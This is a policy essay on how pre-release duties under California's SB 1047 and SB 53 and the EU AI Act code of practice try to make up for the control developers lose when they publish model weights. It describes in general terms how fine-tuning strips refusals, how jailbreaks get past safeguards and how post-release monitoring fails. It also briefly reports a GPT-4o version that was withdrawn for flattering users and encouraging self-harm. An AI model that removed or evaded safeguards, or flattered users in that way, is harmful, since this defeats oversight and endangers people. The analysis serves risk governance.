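# Pre-release duties in place of ongoing control for open-weight AI models

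## What a developer loses when model weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of the ways AI companies monitor a product after launch, because those methods work only while the company alone runs the model. In response, some legislators, companies and researchers have proposed or adopted release-time duties, which a developer must meet before it publishes. Judging whether these duties can replace the lost control requires listing what that control included.

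### From hosted model to downloaded file

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers used in those calculations. A 2024 report on open models by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that training sets the weights by running the model on many examples, and that the weights determine how the model behaves. The weights are stored in files, which a developer can keep private or publish.

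*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the ways of releasing a model on a scale from closed to open. At the closed end, a company keeps the model to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. Other companies offer a finished application or an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends requests to the model on the company's machines. Some also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on their own data, without giving them the weights. With Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, users download the weights. Most developers of such models keep back the training data and code, although people often call the models open source.

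Questions to a hosted model go to the developer's servers, where the developer can filter and log them. A downloaded model may run on a laptop, on rented cloud machines or at a specialised hosting firm, and by default the developer sees none of this, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the capable open-weight models of September 2026. It also cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capability.

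Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also modify the model. Training a large model from scratch is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues put the Llama 2 series at 3.3 million hours of processor time, or around $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill, and the same technique can adapt a model to a neglected language or stop it from refusing harmful requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Users also sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it on ordinary data.

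### Why nobody can take a release back

A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot reverse that decision, because anyone who has the files can store them or pass them on. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.ai. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their own copies, which is a real barrier for casual users but does not remove copies already downloaded. Meta tried to limit who could obtain its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the weights leaked online. Mistral AI chose to publish Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but enforcing it requires finding the person who broke it.

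Some releases are harder to contain than others. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal takedown demand is more effective than it is against a private laptop. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds two partial remedies. Halting downloads slows the spread, and replacing the model with a safer version makes the old one obsolete sooner. Both reduce the number of future copies, but neither affects a copy already held by a determined attacker, the kind of person most safety rules are meant to stop.

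### The six functions of ongoing control

Ongoing control is what a developer can do after release while it alone runs the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists four functions that a host keeps: updating filters, revoking access, monitoring use and shutting the system down. A host can also check identities and learn from how the model is used, which makes six functions in total.

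1. Detecting misuse. A provider that logs requests can notice an account asking for one working exploit after another.
2. Telling users apart. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding software flaws, before the public could have it.
3. Blocking requests. A filter in front of the model can stop a question about enhancing a pathogen before the model produces an answer.
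4. Patching. A host that corrects a fault corrects it for every user at once.
5. Withdrawing the model. In April 2025 OpenAI put an earlier version of GPT-4o back in service after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm.
6. Learning from incidents. Interaction logs show a host how an attack got past its safeguards, so that it can prepare for the next one.

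Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. If evaluators had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and hoped that people switched to it.

Publication affects the six to different degrees. A developer can ship content filters with the weights, which helps honest businesses that build on the model, but a hostile user will leave them out. The developer can still release patches, but downstream developers may ignore them. It could arrange some monitoring with commercial hosts, since they know which models they are running, but there is nobody to arrange it with when a model runs on private hardware. Checks on who the user is disappear almost completely. Outside researchers can examine an open model more closely than a closed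 one, which recovers part of the learning, though without any record of what users did. Losing sight of how people use the model causes much of the damage by itself, because the developer then seldom learns that there is anything to patch.

Hosted control is still unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate, though the rate has been falling. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safe. They note that a request to find vulnerabilities in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. So release-time duties do not have to match a perfect system to give comparable assurance, meaning confidence, justified by evidence, that risk stays below a stated level. But they do have to make up for losing a host's ability to try again when a safeguard fails.

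### Benefits, and the risk that a release adds

A developer could keep all six functions by never publishing its weights, but others would then lose the benefits of open models. Open weights let a hospital or a bank run a model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. Scientists need them for several kinds of safety research that an API does not permit, and for repeating old experiments, since companies regularly retire their closed models. Small firms and poorer countries can adapt a system they could not afford to train, and people outside a few laboratories get a say in what counts as acceptable behaviour for a model. Security teams can use open models to look for flaws in their own systems. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and argues that the greater danger at present is that government will harm innovation and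 liberty by favouring one kind of model over another. Kapoor and colleagues are broadly sympathetic to open models, but they note that much research needs the training data as well as the weights, and that open models are unlikely to make the market for chips and computing less concentrated.

Most participants in the debate weigh these benefits against a particular release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues developed a six-step method for assessing this risk. The analyst identifies the threat, including the attackers and their resources, then describes existing defences and the risk that exists without open models. The analyst next presents evidence of added risk, estimates how easily society could defend against it, and states uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to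 seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete.

They also assessed two cases in February 2024. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they found considerable marginal risk, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person and no developer can recall the model. For automated detection of software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk low, on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Thinking Machines, which publishes weights itself, cites more recent evidence in its July 2026 statement *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits without human guidance. Mythos is a closed model, but open models are a few months behind,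 so the low estimate from 2024 needs to be redone.

How much risk a release appears to add depends on the baseline. NTIA compared open models with closed models of the same class, with other technology such as search engines, and with weights already in circulation. Thinking Machines used the comparison with existing open weights when it published its Inkling models, concluding that they were not likely to add material risk. That argument is reasonable for one release but a poor guide to a series of them, because every model that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increments can add up to a large total. NTIA likewise wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It also conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. Kapoor and colleagues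 do not claim that their method can settle release decisions, since it cannot weigh risk against benefit or account for dangers that nobody has yet imagined.

### Five kinds of release-time duty

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey covering the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, finds that practice differs significantly between developers and between jurisdictions, and that there are no commonly adopted standards. Nevertheless, most proposals from lawmakers, companies and researchers fall under five headings.

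One pre-release check is testing after adversarial fine-tuning. The developer trains its own model further to remove safeguards or raise dangerous capabilities, then measures what the altered model can do. Thinking Machines did this with Inkling, reasoning that refusals are not a durable safeguard once users can train them away. It produced variants that complied with harmful requests, tested their weapons-related and cyber skills, and found no new uplift over existing open models. The reliability of such a result depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out the most a model can do. A simpler test leaves the weights unchanged but switches off the protections of the developer's online service. DeepSeek plans to evaluate candidates for download this way, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

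Two other duties, tamper resistance and the removal of hazardous knowledge, change the model itself. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to the weights or internal states that alter the model's behaviour. A claim of tamper resistance means little unless the developer states the kind of attack and its budget, because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and developers can at best make that laborious. To remove hazardous knowledge, developers filter material on, say, biological weapons out of the training data, or try to make a finished model unlearn it, so that an attacker has to teach the model a skill it lacks. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers rated the curation of training data as one of the two most important techniques available, along with audits that give outsiders full access to the model. Removing knowledge is less suited to preventing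 offensive hacking, because defenders need most of the same knowledge.

Staged or delayed release postpones publication of the weights. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that starts with API access for a limited group, then widens to monitored public access and may include hosted fine-tuning. The weights are released only if the evidence supports each step. During the earlier stages, the host keeps its logs and can still revoke access, while defenders use the time to repair their systems. How long that takes is uncertain. NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research on a model's social effects needs weeks, months or sometimes years.

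The remaining duty is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a rule requires more safeguards or forbids release. DeepSeek adopted one in December 2026. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, the company will not publish the weights of a model at or above the global frontier unless it can show that the residual risk (the risk left after all safeguards) is well below its red lines. Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds should be stricter for open weights than for hosted models, because a hosted service has further safeguards that reduce some of the risk. Thresholds depend on testing, though, and a poor test will misjudge whether a model has reached them.

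### Judging a duty against the control it replaces

Even duties that sound equally strict differ in which of the six functions they replace, on what evidence, and for how long after release. A staged release preserves all six functions while the weights stay on the developer's servers, but all six end on the day of publication. Filtering the training data partly replaces the blocking of requests, and the effect lasts in each copy until someone trains the missing knowledge back in. A fine-tuning test doesn't replace blocking or detection, but it estimates how much harm could follow once nobody can do either.

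Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. This also applies to hosted models, but their developers continue to collect evidence after launch. The developer of an open-weight model has to decide whether to publish the weights based on what it knows at the time, and its tests cover only the attack methods its evaluators have by then. The weights will still be available to people who later have new methods and cheaper hardware.

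## California's SB 1047 and the federal report of 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to produce evidence about a model's dangers before releasing it. The legislature amended it ten times and passed it at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In July, while the bill was in the Assembly, NTIA published its report on open models, which advised the federal government to monitor the evidence and not to restrict open weights at that time.

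### The duties in the final text

The bill that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to very large models. A "covered model" was one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. That cost is over sixteen times what Kapoor and colleagues estimated for the whole Llama 2 series. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one, with the same duties, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts.

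The duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included crimes on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, and anything of comparable gravity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. This exclusion is a version of the marginal-risk test, but its baseline leaves out other covered models and their derivatives, so a developer could not have excused giving out dangerous information by pointing to an equally large model already in circulation.

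Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a version of it. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm from the model and its derivatives, and how the tests accounted for later modification. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make harmful acts traceable to the model. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.

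SB 1047 would have required outside auditors to check compliance every year from 2026. It would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

The bill's "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations. The wording on fine-tuned copies is odd because, taken literally, it covered them only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and removing a model's refusals usually costs far less. This gap may have mattered less than it seems, because the protocol had to cover "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include any fine-tuning and any removal of safeguards.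 The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a defence of the final bill, describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

### How published copies left the shutdown duty

Early drafts of SB 1047 made no exception for downloaded copies of a model. The text that the California Legislature filed on 8 April 2024 defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, with all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which could be any individual or organisation. No developer could do that for weights that strangers had downloaded. A developer could avoid this requirement by making a "positive safety determination", for which it had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, with a margin for later modification. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside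 experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out, so a developer could publish weights under this draft only after reasonably excluding hazardous capabilities in versions it had not made.

Opponents warned that companies such as Meta would close their models to reduce their liability. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Wiener promised changes to how the bill treated shutdown and heavily fine-tuned models.

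The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature filed on 5 June limited the shutdown requirement to machines held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. It also exempted models obtained under a licence available to anyone without negotiation, as open-weight licences generally are. A copy fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original computing power no longer counted as a derivative. The bill also lowered the standard of proof. Developers now had to give "reasonable assurance" against a hazardous capability rather than exclude the possibility of one, and the bill explained that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Their tests still had to allow for modification by others.

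The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed removing the bill's exemption for models that a developer had certified as lacking hazardous capabilities. The change was adopted, so every covered model became subject to the full set of duties.

The final text narrowed the definition of shutdown to cover training and any models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that this excludes copies of released weights held by others. The same limit applied to the developer's duties to secure derivatives against misuse and to report their safety incidents within 72 hours. It did not apply to the duties to test derivatives, safeguard them, and hold back a model if its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The bill therefore dropped the shutdown requirement for published copies, but required developers to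 predict before release what other people might do to the model.

### Vouching for other people's changes

On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which make or host open models, wrote to Wiener that the bill required developers to certify outcomes that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify". They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that no customer will use it to write a ransom note. They objected mainly to the protocol, which had to name tests and results sufficient for reasonable assurance about both the model and its derivatives. They wanted the law to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to what each could control.

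House Science Committee Democrats raised a more basic doubt in a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly. They called AI safety an unsolved technical challenge and said the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were significantly underdeveloped. In an earlier letter to Wiener, they had cited the NTIA report and academic work by Kapoor and colleagues.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in open-source AI companies, objected that the July text set no minimum cost or computing power for derivatives, and so, in its reading, covered anyone who altered a covered model. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that under the final text, a person who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations. This protected small firms, but it also exempted from the bill anyone who stripped a model's safeguards while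 spending less than that, even though the original developer had to consider that possibility in advance.

The bill's defenders replied that it required reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in a similar situation. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls this an extremely common legal standard. Negligence law already demands it, and developers could choose their own methods. By the time both chambers voted, "reasonable care" had replaced the "reasonable assurance" that Mozilla and its co-signatories had attacked. In judging care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

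This answers much of the objection. A developer cannot try every modification, but it can fine-tune its own model by the known methods on a realistic attacker's budget, as Thinking Machines later did with Inkling, and a court can judge whether it did so competently. The comparison with a word processor is also weak because the bill covered only very large harms that a model caused or materially enabled. Andreessen Horowitz disputed that the bill merely restated existing law, arguing that software contracts often bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. That argument is fair for ordinary software but weaker when the harm is mass death or a wrecked power grid.

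The reply is less convincing about attack methods that appear only after release. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would probably have met its duty even if a new technique later revealed a dangerous capability. Reasonable care is a standard for assigning blame for a harm, and meeting it doesn't guarantee any particular level of assurance. The comparison with other developers could also have lowered the standard. If all developers of comparable models test them poorly, poor testing looks normal. A developer of open weights might also have cited the protocol of a closed competitor that relied on filters and bans.

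### The veto

The official reasons for the veto did not resolve this dispute, because Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention open weights or derivatives. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system ran in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that a California-only law might be warranted.

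His point about size applies equally to open-weight and hosted models, since a small model that anyone can download might fall below a threshold based on training cost. His preference for looking at the setting is harder to apply to published weights, because the developer cannot know where the copies will run.

### What would have changed the federal advice

NTIA wrote its report under Executive Order 14110, which required it to analyse the benefits and risks of powerful models with widely available weights. Most commenters in its consultation agreed that it should look at marginal risk. GitHub, the code-hosting company, told the agency that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions.

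NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded all three baselines (closed models, other technology and weights already public). Other technology included AI models outside the report's scope, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Evidence that a coming generation of models posed substantially greater risks than all three baselines would have supported restrictions, but NTIA found such risks difficult to assess with the evidence it had.

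Such evidence tends to come late because researchers mostly study models that have already been released, and NTIA expected this to persist unless research and monitoring improved. If open models trail the best closed ones by several months, dangerous skills in closed models can give partial early warning of what open models will be able to do, but only if a government can test for those skills and act within those months. SB 1047's repeatable tests and published audit reports would have supplied some of the missing evidence for the largest models.

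### What SB 53 kept

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that Newsom convened a working group of experts on frontier AI after vetoing SB 1047. Wiener then returned with a less restrictive bill, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In a statement published by the Office of the Governor of California (2025), the working group's leaders praised the law as a step towards a policy of "trust but verify". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept much of the paperwork SB 1047 required around a model's release but dropped the power to block the release.

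| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations; the fuller duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Must explain how tests deal with later modification | Developer describes its own thresholds and mitigations; no required test for modification by others |
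| Risk assessment | Before release, with records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Summary of assessments under the developer's own plan, published by the time of release |
| Ban on release | If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | None |
| Shutdown | For copies the developer controls | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the developer must report how far outside evaluators took part |
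| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Publishing a model's weights triggers SB 53's reporting duties, because the law defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying. The law adds no further duties for open-weight releases, and its one item on protecting weights covers only unreleased ones. A large developer must follow the plan it publishes and must not make materially false statements about doing so. If it promises to test after adversarial fine-tuning, it must run those tests, but the law does not require it to make that promise. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as writing the companies' existing voluntary commitments into law, which is a fair description because the law demands little beyond them.

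Frontier developers with less revenue only need to include basic information in the report at release, such as the date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this date would give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not include the audit requirement.

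SB 53 also prevents cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so any return to stricter duties in California would have to come from the state. The legislature noted in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

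## The European Union's code for models with systemic risk

California's final law left the decision to release a model with its developer. The European Union's AI Act goes further for the most capable models, whose developers have had to assess and reduce serious risks since 2 August 2025, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and a developer that signs its safety chapter promises not to release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The chapter has no separate rules for open weights, so signatories that publish weights take on the same commitments as those that host their models, including several that continue after release.

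### Where the open-source exemptions end

The Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider is the company that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name, including by offering it for download. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

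According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the first two duties do not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. A provider from outside the EU may also be exempt from appointing a representative there. The licence must allow use, modification and distribution without monetisation, so downloadable weights alone do not qualify a model for the exemptions.

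All three exemptions end when a model is classified as having systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and that has significant effects on the EU market which can spread widely. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. This threshold is a tenth of California's and has no minimum cost attached. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, which partly addresses Newsom's objection that size thresholds miss dangerous smaller models.

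A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

Many developers of open-weight models could make this argument, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. But comparing a model with the current frontier makes more sense for hosted models than for published ones. Weights that could help an attacker in January can still help one in July, even if closed models have become much more capable since then. A rule based on this comparison could release a developer from these duties just because a competitor has a more dangerous model.

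The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter worried that the threshold would cover too many models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they explained that they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, but the consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10^25.

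The provider of a model in this class has four further duties, listed on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model just above the threshold for presumed systemic risk, that is about 3.3×10^24 operations, far more than anyone needs to remove its refusals. As under SB 1047, a person who removes safeguards using little compute has none of the developer's duties.

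### What a signatory does before release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Following them helps a provider show compliance with Article 55 but is not conclusive evidence of it. Before release, a signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats these steps.

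Every assessment covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The possible sources of risk include "release and distribution strategies" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore assess what risk publication adds.

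The rule on elicitation matters most for open weights. Evaluators must bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and fine-tuning is one of the methods the chapter suggests. An open-weight developer probably could not meet this standard without adversarial fine-tuning. A separate rule requires evaluations to check how well the safeguards work under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. The more the case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thorough this check must be. The evaluation team should have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

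The developer must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it has searched for them and found none. Another exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must also have no known differences, such as in its safeguards, that would make it materially more dangerous.

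This exception is a form of the marginal-risk argument, with some protection against a series of small increases in risk. The reference model must have undergone a full assessment or reached the market before the chapter was public, so a model that skipped part of its assessment does not seem to qualify as the next reference. A hosted model is also a poor reference for an open release, because its server-side filters do not apply to released weights.

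To decide which risks are acceptable, a signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then adds a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later gains in capability, and safeguards that people circumvent or deactivate. A developer that publishes its weights should assume that someone will deactivate the safeguards, so it needs a wide margin. However, the chapter does not specify the tiers or the size of the margin, and the signatory chooses and justifies its own figure.

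METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how much depends on this choice. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template based on the code and does not endorse it as an ideal framework. One sample tier covers models that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to set up identity checks for anyone using its advanced hacking abilities. A company that adopted this tier could not publish such a model's weights, because it could not check who uses downloaded copies. Another company could sign the same code and choose a different safeguard.

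The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the developer intends to release the model. Jailbreaking means getting past safeguards through the wording of a request, without changing the weights. A refusal that withstands jailbreaking might be adequate on a monitored service but useless once people can download the model and fine-tune it. It is not yet known whether any safeguard can stay sufficiently robust against fine-tuning attacks for long. If none can, a developer may publish weights only when the model would be acceptable without its safeguards, and the rule then becomes in effect a capability threshold that each developer sets for itself.

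Other safeguards on the chapter's list suit open models better, including filtering the training data and staging access. Staging can mean limiting an API to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, or "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". The word "initially" suggests that the drafters considered publication a legitimate final stage.

### What remains possible after publication

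The commitments to monitor a model and respond to problems also apply to open-weight developers, but their ability to fulfil them varies considerably.

| Measure | Can an open-weight developer fulfil it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluation with attacker-level elicitation | Yes, before release |
| Outside evaluation | Yes, before release; outsiders can also test the published weights |
| Risk tiers, safety margin and decision to proceed | Yes, before release |
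| Filtering of training data | Yes, before release |
| Protection of weights against theft | Yes; the commitment ends on publication |
| Monitoring through forums, code repositories and user reports | In part, after release |
| Reporting of serious incidents | In part, for incidents it hears about |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | In part; it can stop its own downloads |
| Limiting access to vetted users | Only on a hosted service |
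| Filtering and logging of requests | Only on a hosted service |

The commitment to protect weights also exempts any model less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is sensible as a rule against theft, since a thief could download a better model instead. But it also means that whenever a more capable open-weight model is released, the commitment no longer covers the models it surpasses.

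Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods for monitoring a model after release. Several don't require the developer to host the model: bug bounties, incident report forms, work with academic researchers, and searches of public forums or known malware for signs of use. A signatory must consider the list but need not adopt every method. If it also runs a service based on its own model, it must monitor the model there. An open-weight developer with a popular chatbot can therefore learn something about misuse, but mostly from people who use the chatbot, and a careful attacker would use a private copy instead.

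Developers must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Publishing the weights is one permitted way to do this. It gives open developers an advantage, because researchers can try attacks that an API would not allow, without asking permission.

*Beyond the Binary* interprets the code as encouraging developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring is hard after release. The code's safety chapter contains no such instruction, but its practical effect is similar. Of the six functions a host performs, the chapter's monitoring rules recover part of one (learning from incidents) and very little of another (detecting misuse).

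### A provider that wants to publish

Suppose a company trains a model with 3×10^25 operations and plans to publish the weights. It notifies the Commission, fails to persuade the Commission that the model lags behind the frontier, and follows the code. Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release, the company must finish the general framework describing how it manages risk.

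The company then writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and what foreseeable events would undermine that conclusion. It also compares the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when evaluators have drawn out its full capabilities. The two may differ greatly for a hosted model, and the company can cite its filters to explain why the higher figure is tolerable. It can't make that argument for published weights, so it should rely on the higher figure. The report also includes the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, available reports by outside evaluators, and an account of each safeguard's limits.

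During testing, the company finds that fine-tuning removes the model's refusals. If the altered model still stays far enough below the company's tiers, the company can publish the weights, because its case for release never depended on the refusals. Thinking Machines reasoned in a similar way about Inkling, though without fixed tiers. If the altered model reaches a tier the company considers unacceptable for an open release, the company must withhold the weights, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. Meanwhile, it could offer the model through an API if filters and identity checks made the risk acceptable there. Releasing the weights later would materially change what users could do with the model, so the company would probably need to complete a new assessment and update its report first.

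The AI Office does not have to approve the release. The company must normally submit the report by release day, but it can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and has received an interim report. The interim report must justify the decision to release the model but need not include the full test results. If those results are weak, a company that hosts its model can still restrict access. A company that has published the weights cannot restrict copies people have already downloaded, and the AI Office might first see the full results three weeks after downloads began.

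A safeguard might also hold in testing and fail six months later, when someone discovers a better fine-tuning attack. The company would then have to update its report, because the discovery undermines the earlier evaluation, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. If the risk is no longer acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". Once the weights are published, the company can do little more than take down its own files. Withdrawal may even end its duty to monitor, since under the chapter this monitoring lasts until the model's retirement from the market.

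If the failure contributes to serious harm, the company also has to report the incident. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period begins when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company that hosts its model might discover this from its logs, whereas an open-weight developer may have to wait for a police report, a newspaper article or a message from a victim.

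The failure would not by itself prove that the company had broken its commitments. That would depend largely on whether its tests were state of the art and whether its margin allowed for better attacks. The chapter requires evaluators to consider the probability that a safeguard will become less effective, which SB 1047 did not explicitly require. But the chapter gives no figure for an adequate margin, and a regulator would find it hard to show afterwards that a particular margin had been too small.

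### Enforcement and signatures

Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fulfilled every commitment as acting in good faith. Since then the Commission has been able to enforce all the duties on general-purpose models, including through fines. Providers of models that reached the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *Article 93* page. It can request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, and the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider before any request. These powers are useful mainly while a model is hosted, or if the Commission learns of a danger before the weights are public. The threat of fines may also make developers test more carefully before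 they publish.

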